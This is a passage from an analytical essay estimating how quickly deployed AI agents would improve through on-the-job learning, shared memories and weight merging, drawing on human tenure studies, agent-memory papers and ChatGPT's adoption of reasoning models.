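where e is about 2.718 and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the number of days that sets the pace. After τ days an agent has always closed 63 percent of the gap. The table gives the share closed for a fast learner, a middling one and a slow one.

| Working days since the update | τ = 5 days | τ = 60 days | τ = 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 98% | 28% | 8% |
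| 60 | over 99% | 63% | 21% |
| 120 | over 99% | 86% | 38% |

Suppose a million agents get the update on the same morning, with τ at 60 days, and each could eventually become 40 percent more useful. The fleet would be 0.7 percent more useful after one day, 11 percent after 20 days, 25 percent after 60 and 35 percent after 120. Its output would start rising quickly on the release date, without an immediate jump, and level off over the following months. The rise would be visible in the fleet's total output because all the agents would start learning on the same day. When a million people start new jobs, their start dates are spread throughout the year, so their learning hardly shows in the total.

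If τ were 5 days, the fleet would gain 39 percent within a month, which most people would call a jump. So people who disagree about sudden gains are partly disagreeing about the size of τ.

Agents in a real fleet do many kinds of work. If half of them had a τ of 5 days and the other half a τ of 250 days, the average agent would have closed 53 percent of its gap after 20 days but only 69 percent after 120. The average would rise almost in a step, then climb slowly for a long time.

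Psychologists have found the same effect in people. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* recounts an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people learning skills in 24 experiments. An exponential curve like the one above fit individuals' learning better than a power function in more than 80 percent of cases, but averaging people together produced a power function. *Refining the Law of Practice* reports that an exponential curve with a slow start fit best on a clear majority of the tasks it covers, so people improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. These experiments measured how fast people responded in practised tasks, so they support the general shape of the curve but give no value of τ for office work.

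### How long people take

De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben (2016), in *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles*, followed 284 new hires at a Dutch telephone company's call centre and measured performance by the average time each person took to handle a call. The new hires performed 48 percent better after six months than in their first month, and 64 percent better after a year. The second half-year added 16 percentage points, a third of what the first had added. If the curve is exponential, its time constant τ is about five and a half months and the eventual gain is about 72 percent.

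That is a rough fit. De Grip and colleagues found that their data closely matched a logarithmic curve, which rises faster at first and never quite levels off. The measure counts speed, and they found some evidence that quality fell slightly as speed rose. The new hires worked an average of only 24 hours a week, so five and a half months comes to about 570 hours, or 71 eight-hour days. An agent answering calls around the clock could work 570 hours in 24 days, if there were enough calls.

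Many jobs take longer. In *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked managers at Danish firms how long a newcomer with no relevant experience would need to become fully productive in the firm's most common occupation. About half said one year, about 40 percent said at least three years, and 10 percent said at least five. If "fully productive" means having closed 95 percent of the gap, which takes three times τ, then τ is roughly 80 working days for a one-year job and 250 for a three-year job, the slowest column in the table. These were mostly entry-level jobs, so lawyers or engineers might need longer.

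Caplin and colleagues also asked how far experience elsewhere could replace time at the firm. In jobs that take many years to master, a year or two of relevant experience shortened the learning period by about the same amount, and further years helped less. In jobs that people master quickly, earlier experience was a poor substitute. A language model is like a new hire who has read a great deal about an occupation but never held a job. If the Danish managers are right, the model's general knowledge will save some time, but it will still need time to get to know the firm.

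Agents may be faster than people because they do not get tired and already read and type quickly, so they don't need some of the practice that makes a call-centre worker faster. But they need more examples than people do to learn the same thing, as Greenblatt pointed out.

Agents that already keep notes show a similar curve. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a system that saves effort by reusing its past runs starts with none, so it has to work through each request in full. It improves quickly as its records accumulate, then levels off. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents with a growing memory bank gradually pull ahead of agents without one over a long series of tasks, and their lead is clearest towards the end.

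### Four thousand years a day

If a working year is 2,000 hours, a million instances working eight hours a day gain about 4,000 worker-years of experience every day. Spread evenly over 400 occupations, that is ten worker-years per occupation per day, more than three times the experience a newcomer needs to learn a job that takes three years to learn.

If the copies can merge what they learn, and if even the thousandth copy still sees something new, their experience would produce general lessons very quickly. Suppose a tax authority changes its online form so that it rejects dates in the old format. Thousands of agents would hit the problem on the first morning, and by the afternoon they would all be using one working solution.

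Very little of those 4,000 years of experience comes from any one office. An agent at a small manufacturer gets eight hours of experience there each day, or 24 if there is enough for it to do. The manufacturer closes its books once a month, so the agent can learn from doing that only once a month, even if a million agents are working at other companies. It also can't learn which supplier always invoices late, or which manager wants to hear bad news by telephone, until something happens that reveals it.

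The limit comes from the number of rounds a skill requires. If an agent has to try something, see the result and adjust *k* times, and each round takes *d* days, then it cannot acquire the skill in less than

*k* × *d*

days, however many copies are working. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, usually gets a reaction from the user within an hour, according to Jackson and colleagues, and thirty of Cursor's five-hour training cycles would take about six days. Thirty rounds of closing the monthly accounts would take two and a half years.

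### Whether practice in the real world can be skipped

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most work a developer cannot avoid the wait for gains to build up by having its model practise in advance. He disputes the idea that AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre would soon become superintelligent at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks that an AI improving itself against tests would get better at the tests but disappoint outside the laboratory.

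He argues that people need practice to become good at most things, and that AI companies lack the material for it. The internet has plenty of commentary on most jobs but very few records of people doing them. Programming is the exception, since the code is the work. In his view, a more efficient learner would not solve the problem if the relevant data do not exist: "Even OOMs [orders of magnitude] of increase in sample efficiency get you nowhere".

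Reed thinks simulation fails too, because a model in a data centre has no reliable way to check its own progress at a skill it does not yet understand. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench code changes that automatic graders accepted. Some information also doesn't exist until customers and competitors react to something. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning alone, but his plan is useless about five minutes in.

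Reed thinks a better learning method would not solve this, because researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell which of two methods learns better. If so, the first release would probably learn badly, and its developer would find out why by watching customers use it. Patel also expects an early version to be broken. Reed and Patel agree that AI will get much of its ability from working throughout the economy. That would make the number of agents in use very important, but the agents could not have that ability when first released.

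Reed describes his claims as bombastic and calls part of the argument a guess. The strongest reading of that argument seems overstated, because agents with fixed weights have improved greatly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Training before release evidently carries over to a good deal of paid work. But those projects end when the client gets the files, so they provide little evidence of how agents would perform in the third month of a job.

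His argument also supports the need for contact with the real world more strongly than the need to learn one step at a time. Ten thousand shops can try ten thousand prices in a single day and together learn a lot about prices. Attempts have to happen in sequence only when each one depends on the result of the last, as when a company raising money from investors learns from one round before it begins the next. The need for real-world practice therefore delays local lessons, and lessons with slow results, far more than it delays others.

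### Starting with a backlog

Reed's claim that the data do not exist is weakest for the jobs agents already do, because agents at work leave records. Suppose an agent spent *n* days in an office before the update, and reading the record of a day is worth a share *s* of living through it with the ability to learn. Then on the first morning the agent has already closed

1 − e^(−*sn*/τ)

of the gap. With 120 days of records, a τ of 60 days and *s* at one half, that is 63 percent. With *s* at one tenth, it is 18 percent. The longer agents have been at work before the update, the larger this first-day gain would be. It is the best version of the overhang argument, since something really has piled up unused.

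Developers have begun to sell a simple form of on-the-job learning. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a feature called dreaming, which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that searches past sessions for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents have settled on, and preferences that a team shares. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run reads the agent's existing notes and between 1 and 100 past transcripts, then writes a new set of notes with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. A run takes from a few minutes to a few hours. An agent that handles ten sessions a day would produce 100 transcripts in two working weeks, so a single run could process two weeks of work within a few hours.

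Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests once they had this feature. Anthropic does not give the starting rate, and a rise from 10 to 60 percent would matter far more than a rise from 1 to 6 percent. The lessons that helped were workarounds for problems with particular file types and tools, and such workarounds fit easily into a note.

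IBM has a similar system in its commercial products and has published fuller results. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents draw one to three short lessons from each of their past attempts, then merged the lessons into a smaller set of guidelines. On the AppWorld test, DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong model, completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks when it had all 191 guidelines. The best number of guidelines differed from model to model.

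Both results show that stored experience can produce a gain on the first day. They also imply that a later update could add less, because customers can already get this part of the gain without any change to the weights. The same applies to written company knowledge. Patel points out that an AI worker could read all of a firm's internal messages and files in Slack and Drive within minutes. Today's agents can already search these, so they would add to a sudden gain only through information that today's agents fail to take in.

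Old records have other limits. *CARE* (2026) describes training a customer-service agent on the logs of the system it was to replace, along with conversations that human staff had handled. The logs were "abundant but uneven", and a conversation could read fluently even when the agent's action contradicted the company's data. The training procedure therefore admits only conversations that pass checks on language, structure and evidence, and leaves a gap where a record fails. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) similarly limits its bank of 623 past runs to those whose final result an automatic checker had accepted. Very easy tasks offered little to learn, and tasks that no agent had completed produced no successful runs to store.

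Those runs came from test environments with built-in checkers. In most offices, nobody recorded whether the forecast was any good. A log also shows only what happened after the agent's chosen action, not what would have happened after a different one. *s* may be close to 1 for facts and workarounds, but it is probably much lower for judgment, such as how hard to press a client whose payment is late.

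Some customers have no backlog. Anthropic does not offer dreaming to companies whose contracts bar it from keeping their data, unless they run the agents on their own machines. Dreaming was still a research preview in late 2026.

Practice can replace some of the missing records. Agents that learn only on the job start with an empty memory and improve after failing at their first tasks. *DAEDALUS* (2026) avoids the empty start by sending helper agents to explore a piece of software and invent tasks with criteria for success. Another agent attempts the tasks and keeps what it learns. The resulting memory was competitive with memory that other methods built from the benchmark's training tasks. This kind of practice should work well for an unfamiliar database, but it cannot reveal what the finance director thinks of the quarterly forecast, for the reason Reed gives.

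A study of human workers helps show how suddenly recorded lessons pay off. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from millions of transcripts what the most successful staff did, according to *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, a summary from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. The assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices and the less skilled, while the most experienced staff gained very little.

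New staff had the assistant's lessons from the first day, but their gains built up over months. In a chart in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, new staff with and without the assistant all started at around 1.75 solved problems an hour, and those who had it from the start climbed steadily to about 3.4. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as staff with six months and no assistant. If that means they learned three times as fast, τ fell to a third of its value without the assistant. An AI agent could load the same lessons at once, so its curve should be steeper, but it would still have to find out which lessons suited its own customers.

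Once one agent has learned a workplace, a second copy need not start again, and factories show a similar effect. *Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012) summarises a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant where every tenfold increase in the number of cars built halved the defect rate. When the plant added a second shift, the new shift's defect rate started out below the first shift's, although its workers were new to the line. Much of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and procedures. An office's notes, or a set of weights trained on its work, could likewise pass on what the first agent learned, so only that agent would need months to learn the workplace.

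### Late and missing feedback

An agent that gets no reaction to its work has little to learn from. Let *d* be the delay in days before the first useful feedback arrives, and *f* the share of the agent's work that ever gets any. A rough way to include both is to replace *t*/τ in the learning curve with

*f* × (*t* − *d*) / τ

for all days after *d*. With τ at 60 days, an agent whose feedback takes 20 days to arrive closes 49 percent of the gap by day 60, where the table gives 63. If in addition only a quarter of its work gets any feedback, it closes 15 percent by day 60 and 34 percent by day 120. In this example the missing feedback does far more harm than the delay, because the delay costs 20 days once while the missing feedback makes all later learning four times slower.

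Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. In the factory, engineers can fit instruments that score everything it does. In a home, feedback is occasional at best, and a failing sensor may send false readings. The researchers accept that their case for continual learning does not apply where there is no reward signal at all. In much office work, feedback is closer to what the robot gets in a home. A manager who dislikes a report may quietly rewrite it, and unless the agent sees the rewritten version, it will write the next report the same way.

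Feedback can also be so noisy that one workplace can't supply enough of it. Cursor needs large batches of user reactions to make progress, and a single firm might take years to produce that many.

Workplaces also change while agents are learning them. Staff leave, prices move, and new systems replace the ones the agents had mastered. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system in a changing environment gets worse if it stops learning. Some of what agents learn would therefore replace outdated lessons, and agents might level off well below their best performance. On-the-job learning would still be worthwhile, but more of its value would come from preventing decline.

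### What release data would show

A useful chart would plot performance against the number of days since each workplace switched learning on. Customers will switch it on at different times, and a chart by calendar date would mix beginners with agents that had been learning for months. The data should then fit

performance = old level + *J* + *G* × (1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where *J* is the jump on the first day and *G* is the gain that builds up later. If *J* accounts for most of the total, the update was a step. If *J* is close to zero, the update was a ramp, and τ gives its speed.

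The measurements have to be frequent. An agent with a τ of 5 days closes 98 percent of its gap in 20 working days, so in a monthly report it would look the same as an agent that improved overnight. Running averages, such as *MemGuard*'s curves, which average over all tasks so far, make learning look slower than it is. An agent with a τ of 60 days has closed 63 percent of its gap by day 60, but its average over those 60 days is only 37 percent. Results for different jobs should also be kept separate, since a mixture of fast and slow learners can look like a step.

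Companies that join late would be a good test of where the lessons come from. Suppose one group of firms switches learning on in January and a similar group does so in April. If the April agents start at the level where the January agents began, each firm has to build up the gains from scratch. If they start close to the level the January agents have reached by April, the lessons were mostly general and the developer has passed them on. The April firms would then see a sudden gain, although it had built up gradually across the fleet as a whole.

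Some customer firms, chosen at random, should keep learning switched off, because the new model may be better at reasoning than the old one. That improvement would appear on the first day in both groups and would not come from learning on the job.

Giving the same model on the same date to customers with a year of stored sessions and to customers whose contracts forbid storage would show how much the stored sessions contribute. If they provide most of the first-day gain, customers without them should see almost none of it, and their agents should need months to catch up. Banks and hospitals are more likely than other firms to forbid storage, so a fair comparison would measure how much each firm's results changed from before the update.

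## Whether copies can share what they learn

Anthropic's dreaming feature turns past sessions into notes for the agents that use the same store. Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" would require sharing lessons much more widely, so that an agent at a law firm improves from what another copy learned at a shipping company. To do this, a developer could let all the agents read the same notes, add together small changes to their weights, or train one central model on the records of everything they do. Sharing notes is the quickest method and already works to some extent. Changing the weights might pass on skills that nobody can write down, but lessons learned by separate agents tend to damage one another when a developer combines them.

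### Shared notes

A note in a shared store can reach every agent within minutes. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) had ten agents answer 50 questions each while sharing their successful attempts and the rules they drew from them. The agents reached a success rate of 0.62. A single agent needed 500 questions to do as well, so the ten agents learned ten times as fast. This is close to a best case, because all ten worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so an agent could often read how another had solved its current question. The researchers work for Kioxia, a maker of storage chips that would benefit if agents kept more records.

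Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, came closer to ordinary use, with eight simulated users over six days. Their agents shared a library of written procedures. Each night a model read the day's records and proposed changes, and the system adopted a change only if it beat the old version on relevant tasks. Scores on creative tasks rose from 11.6 to 21.8 percent after one night and then stayed there. Much of the improvement came from simple habits, such as checking that a file exists before opening it. Scores on search tasks rose again on the fourth day and scores on safety tasks on the fifth, but the library had not changed the night before either rise, so both may be noise. The system rejected every change proposed on the last two nights. Ma and colleagues compare each day with the first, not with agents that learned separately, so their figures do not show how much sharing added.

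Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, did make that comparison. They simulated 20 people whose agents carried out tasks on websites. With one open model, agents without notes got 36.9 percent of steps right, agents with their own notes got 43.1 percent, and agents that could also read a pool of other agents' procedures got 47.2 percent. In that test an agent had never worked on the website in question, but another agent had. Hu and colleagues then dealt out the same work differently, so that agents had more relevant experience of their own:

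| Share of relevant websites that an agent's own notes covered | What the pool added |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

Pooling what copies learn helps most when an agent starts work that is new to it but familiar to other copies. An agent that has spent a year on the same accounts would gain much less.

Lessons that are true of only one user also have to stay out of the pool. Hu and colleagues stored each procedure with a reminder of which preferences to check, and an agent looked those up in its own user's notes. In another version, agents could also see other people's preferences, labeled by owner. Some agents followed the wrong person's preferences although their instructions forbade it, and on average they completed fewer tasks. Poor lessons also did more harm when they were shared. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents'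 own attempts, scores fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 without it.

Some rules are right in one company and wrong in another. An agent that learned to approve refunds for opened goods at one shop will make mistakes at a shop that doesn't allow them. In *FedWorld* (Hou, 2026), agents exchange rules together with the conditions in which they hold. An agent keeps its own rules and accepts one from outside only if its own rules don't cover the situation and the conditions match. This reduced the harm from conflicting rules in a customer-service test and a simulated household. *FederatedSkill* (2026) describes a server that merges agents' edits to a library of skills, much as programmers merge changes to shared code. The server then adapts the library to each client, because one general library serves very different users badly.

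A person or program also has to keep the pool tidy. In one of Hu and colleagues' coding tests, agents scored 69 using a pool of 40 lessons that a model edited as it went, compared with 63 using a pool that only grew and held 462 lessons. Agents could read only five lessons at a time, so near-duplicates may have crowded out useful ones.

### Adding up changes to the weights

Notes can pass on only what a model can put into words and another copy can use after reading. To share a skill that takes practice, agents would probably have to share changes to their weights. A developer could give each agent a small adapter, train that adapter on the job, and average the adapters from time to time.

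Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fed-SE* with five agents in five environments, including an online shop, a maze and the word game Wordle. All the agents used the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. In each of 20 rounds, every agent attempted tasks, trained its adapter on the successful attempts, and sent the adapter to a server. The server averaged the five adapters and sent the result back. The agents ended with an average success rate of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for agents that trained alone on a fixed set of examples.

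Most of that gap may come from practice. Agents that averaged their adapters but trained only on the fixed examples reached 0.56, so sharing without practice added 0.03. Chen and colleagues did not include agents that practised without sharing, a comparison that would have separated the two effects. In the online shop, the agent that trained alone scored 0.68 and the agents that shared scored 0.66.

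Averaging causes trouble when two jobs need the same weight to move in opposite directions. If bookkeeping requires raising a weight by 0.02 and customer service requires lowering it by 0.02, the average leaves it unchanged and neither agent keeps what it learned. Adding the changes would also cancel them, and can push some weights too far.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, show that training on a single subject can badly damage a model's other abilities even before any merging. They trained an open model with 8 billion weights on science problems. Its science score rose from 60.2 to 76.1, but its average on five general tests fell from 81.0 to 47.1. Each grid of weights can be broken down mathematically into many directions, some of which affect the model's output far more than others. When they blocked changes to the strongest 99 percent of directions,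 the science score reached 85.4 and the general average fell only to 80.1.

They then trained separate copies on science, medicine and finance and combined them without any further training:

merged weights = original weights + science change + medicine change + finance change

With ordinary training, the copies interfered strongly with one another, and merging more copies made the interference worse. With restricted training they combined much more cleanly, although merging all three still reduced performance somewhat. This is good evidence that developers can reduce interference, but the test used only three copies of a small model. Chavan and colleagues leave tests on models with hundreds of billions of weights to future work.

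Merging is also easier before the copies have learned very much. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), merging works well when models stay close to one another, and its gains on large language models are less reliable. In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects AIs that learn from different experience to grow less alike. A developer could keep them close by merging often, as Chen and colleagues did by restarting every agent from the shared average each round. But an agent that keeps restarting from the average may lose what it learned about its own workplace. If the developer instead merges updates one at a time into a single adapter, the order of the updates can make the final model worse, according to *Merge before Forget* (2025).

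### The hive mind

Patel reports a conversation in which the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested a different arrangement, where agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind model". Each agent might be quite specialised, with a general core and the knowledge its job requires. This central model would learn from all of them in batches by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another.

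On a small scale, developers already combine what separately trained models have learned. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models, each with 250 billion weights, and distilling them into one. The central model answers a question, and training then moves its choice at each step of the answer towards the one the specialist in that subject would have made. Training it to copy the specialist's finished answers would be easier, but would give it no guidance on how to recover from its own mistakes. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five specialists in a similar way. Its developers preferred distillation to merging the specialists' weights because merging often produced a "see-saw effect", in which an improvement in one subject made another worse.

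Distillation can also cause forgetting, because the central model may lose abilities that none of its teachers has. *Branch and Consolidate* describes how NVIDIA addressed this for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model by using an earlier version of the model as an extra teacher for subjects that no specialist covered.

Twelve specialists from one laboratory are much easier to combine than a million agents in different offices. The Solar developers knew which specialist to consult on each question. Two accounting agents may have learned opposite ways to record the same invoice, each correct at its own firm, and the central model can't copy both unless it also learns to tell the firms apart. Training also grows with the number of agents. If the central model wrote a thousand practice answers for each of a million agents, it would write a billion per cycle. A developer would probably train it on a sample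 of agents, and might miss what the others had learned.

A developer could also train one model directly on everybody's records, without training specialists first, as Cursor does with its users' reactions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the fixed examples from all five environments together scored 0.49, lower than agents that trained alone, and failed every game of Wordle. The researchers blame conflicting updates. This is weak evidence about what a leading developer could do, however, because larger models learn thousands of subjects together during their first stage of training.

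Agents that pool what they learn would improve in steps, because each batch of shared lessons would give every copy everything the agents had learned since the last one, however slowly they had learned it. Users would see smooth improvement if batches came every few hours, but a batch every six months would look like the release of a better model.

### What the millionth copy would learn

Suppose that one of these methods worked perfectly and every lesson reached every copy. More copies would still help only if they kept finding things that the others had missed. Patel doubted that the millionth AI consultant would find any, and guessed at a power law in the number of instances. In symbols, the gain from *N* copies would be proportional to

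*N*^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that says how quickly the returns diminish. Going from a thousand copies to a million multiplies the gain by 1,000^β, which is about 2 if β is 0.1 and about 8 if β is 0.3.

One way to measure the gain is to count the jobs an agent does between mistakes. If agents that share lessons from a thousand copies make one mistake in every 20 jobs, sharing lessons from a million copies would reduce that to one in 40 if β is 0.1, or about one in 160 if β is 0.3. An employer who checks every job might hardly notice the smaller improvement, but might stop checking after the larger one.

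The exponent β also affects competition between developers. A company with a tenth as many agents as the leader would have 79 percent of the leader's gain if β were 0.1, but only half if it were 0.3. Patel's prediction that rivals would stay close is easier to believe at 0.1, while his prediction that the returns to being ahead would accelerate is easier to believe at 0.3 or above.

### Jobs with long tails

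The reader who told Patel that even the billionth copy would learn something important in AI research was thinking of a job with many rare cases. A simple model helps show what this would mean for the exponent.

Suppose that a job consists of many kinds of case, some common and some rare, and that the whole fleet can handle a kind of case once any copy has met it. Let the *r*-th most common kind turn up in proportion to 1/*r*^*a*. When *a* is 2, rare cases fade quickly, and the hundredth most common kind turns up 10,000 times less often than the most common. When *a* is 1.1, it turns up only about 160 times less often, so the job has a long tail. After the fleet has done *n* jobs, the share of new work that it has never met before falls roughly in proportion to

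1 / *n*^(1 − 1/*a*)

| Jobs the fleet has done | Unfamiliar share of new work, short tail (*a* = 2) | Unfamiliar share of new work, long tail (*a* = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 32% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 17% |

The long-tailed job has far more to gain from a large fleet, even though its exponent is lower (0.09 against 0.5). Going from a thousand jobs to a million removes about 28 percentage points of unfamiliar work in the long-tailed job and 2 in the short-tailed one. Patel's doubt applies to the short-tailed job, where a small fleet soon sees nearly everything, and the reader's reply applies to the long-tailed one, where each extra copy adds little but the fleet always has more to learn. Extra copies can therefore be useful even when the exponent is low, and anyone who estimates the exponent also needs to know how many mistakes the agents still make.

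The model treats all cases as equally important. In medicine or fraud detection, a rare case may matter far more than a common one, which would strengthen the reader's reply. The model also assumes that an agent can learn from a single encounter, but today's agents often need many.

### A group that learns slowly from each example

Kokotajlo thinks this weakness matters less than it seems, because a large group of agents can make up for it by practising a lot. In his comment on Patel's essay, he says the group could also decide what to practise. It could study records of its own work, talk to customers, and identify a skill its agents lack, then put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work on practice environments for that skill.

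Whether the group learns sooner than a person depends on how much of its experience is new. If a person needs *h* hours of practice and the group needs 1,000 times as much data, the group takes about

1,000 × *h* / (*M* × *s*)

hours, where *M* is the number of copies and *s* is the share of their experience that doesn't repeat what another copy has already seen. With 10,000 copies and no repetition, the group takes a tenth as long as the person. If only a tenth of the experience is new, the group and the person tie, and if only a hundredth is new, the group takes ten times as long. Choosing what to practise, as Kokotajlo's group would, is a way to raise *s*, because the copies can spread out over different problems instead of all meeting the common ones.

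For skills that the copies can't practise in parallel, such as Kokotajlo's example of winning a war, *M* would be 1. If a person needed 100 hours to learn the skill, the group would need 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years without a break. Learning to steer one company through bankruptcy poses a similar problem, although experience at other bankrupt companies would help with part of it. Most local lessons are similarly limited, because *M* counts only the agents in one workplace.

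### Measuring the exponent

A developer could estimate β by randomly assigning agents to pools of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. All the pools would use the same model for the same number of weeks, and each would combine only its own members' lessons. The developer would then stop the learning and test every pool on the same new jobs, at companies where none of the agents had worked. If error rates follow a power law, plotting errors against pool size with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line whose steepness is β. Between 10 agents and 1,000, errors would fall by 37 percent if β were 0.1 and by 75 percent if it were 0.3, a difference that a modest experiment could detect.

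Cursor could run a version of this by training copies of its coding model on 1 percent, 10 percent and all of its users' reactions. The results would need a separate line on the graph for each occupation. If the line for bookkeeping flattened after a thousand agents while the line for AI research kept falling, Patel and his reader would both be right about the jobs they had in mind.

Studies with similar charts mostly measure teamwork. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents as their number and working time increase. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with diminishing returns. In both cases, the agents worked together on one task, so neither result measures how much agents gain from lessons other agents learned on earlier jobs.

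*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) hypothesizes a law for stored experience in which returns diminish while the size of the memory and the amount an agent reads from it stay fixed, and improvement resumes when they grow. A test that gave a pool of 10,000 agents the same small memory as a pool of ten could therefore underestimate the exponent. The memory should grow with the pool, and the developer should report how much extra storage and reading this requires. Even then, a line measured up to 10,000 agents would predict results for a million only if it stayed straight over two more factors of ten.

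## How quickly reasoning models changed what users did

However much agents learn, alone or together, their new abilities help only with the work people use them for. Reasoning models are the best recent evidence of how quickly people can start using a new ability, because OpenAI added them to a service that hundreds of millions of people already used. Most ChatGPT users ignored them for almost eleven months. Then OpenAI changed the default, and the share of people using them each day more than tripled within three days.

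### From a menu to a default

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and the full version on December 5. It added two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, to ChatGPT on April 16, 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities", but users had to select them by hand, switching between models for fast replies, reasoning and coding (9to5Mac, 2025). By May 2025 a paying user's menu included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and a newcomer could not tell from the names that o3 was the one for hard problems. Free users had less time to discover reasoning models, since OpenAI first let them try one, o3-mini, at the end of January 2025.

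GPT-5 was released on August 7, 2025, and became the default for everyone who logged in to ChatGPT. It came with a router, a program that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Paying users could still choose the reasoning version. Fortune (2025) quotes an AI executive who traces the idea of combining several models to around 2018, but few people outside the industry had depended on it before.

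On August 10 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the post on his blog, was struck by how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. Fast Company (2025) similarly concluded that many people weren't using AI to its fullest.

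### Who makes the choice

Under the old menu, a person had to know that reasoning models existed, recognise a question that needed one, remember to switch, and wait longer for the answer. The router chose the model for them, though they still had to wait. Users' questions presumably did not get much harder in three days, so most of the rise probably came from OpenAI making a choice that users had seldom made themselves.

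Some of the rise may have had other causes. OpenAI was raising Plus subscribers' limits on reasoning, which would have allowed more use, although Dataconomy reports that Altman justified the higher limits by pointing to growing use. The launch also drew a lot of publicity, which probably led people to try things. On the other hand, OpenAI had not finished the rollout, and the router broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman put it in a post that Willison reproduced. The rise might have been larger had the router worked throughout.

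About three quarters of Plus users still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day. Altman's post doesn't show how many of them used one on other days. If each Plus user had an independent 24 percent chance of using one on any day, about 85 percent would use one at least once in a week. If the same 24 percent used one every day and nobody else did, the weekly figure would also be 24 percent.

A user who goes a day without using a reasoning model has not necessarily missed out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80 percent of conversations, and programming for a relatively small share. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email gains little from a model that reasons for a minute before answering.

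Altman's figures count a person after a single question, so the share of work done with reasoning models was also smaller than the share of users. Suppose a quarter of Plus users each sent a third of their questions to a reasoning model, and that it made those answers 20 percent more useful. If everyone asked the same number of questions, the average answer would improve by less than 2 percent. The new weights reached most users within days, but people used the new ability for a much smaller part of what they did.

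Changing a default for everybody can also anger people. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and objected when OpenAI removed it from the menu. By August 12 OpenAI had restored it for paying users and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Users might object more strongly to losing an agent that had changed through months of learning, because they would have come to rely on its habits.

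### Messages per user

If reasoning models made ChatGPT much more valuable, people might have used it more. Chatterji and colleagues studied use of its consumer plans from November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. The earliest adopters sent slightly fewer messages over 2023 and 2024, then began to send more in late 2024, around when o1 came out. OpenAI says groups of users become more active over time because the models improve and people discover new uses.

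o1 is very unlikely to have been the direct cause, though the timing fits. As late as the summer of 2025, only 7 percent of Plus users and under 1 percent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. OpenAI also added many other features in late 2024, including voice conversations on the web and an editing window for documents and code, and any of these could have brought people back.

The release of o3, which OpenAI described as a step change in ability, had even less visible effect on use. Between April and July 2025, all the growth in total ChatGPT use came from people who had signed up since April, while use by established users seemed to have leveled off.

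Message counts are a poor measure of value, though. A model that answers correctly the first time saves its user follow-up questions, so a better model can lower the count. The share of messages unrelated to work also grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent, and reasoning probably matters less in casual conversation than in a tax calculation.

People also learn to use the product. OpenAI reports that individuals send more messages a day the longer they have used ChatGPT. Part of the gain from any new ability may therefore build up over time as users learn, even when the model does not.

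### Programmers moved faster

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software to hundreds of different AI models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that went through the service. The share handled by reasoning models rose from negligible in early 2025 to more than half by November.

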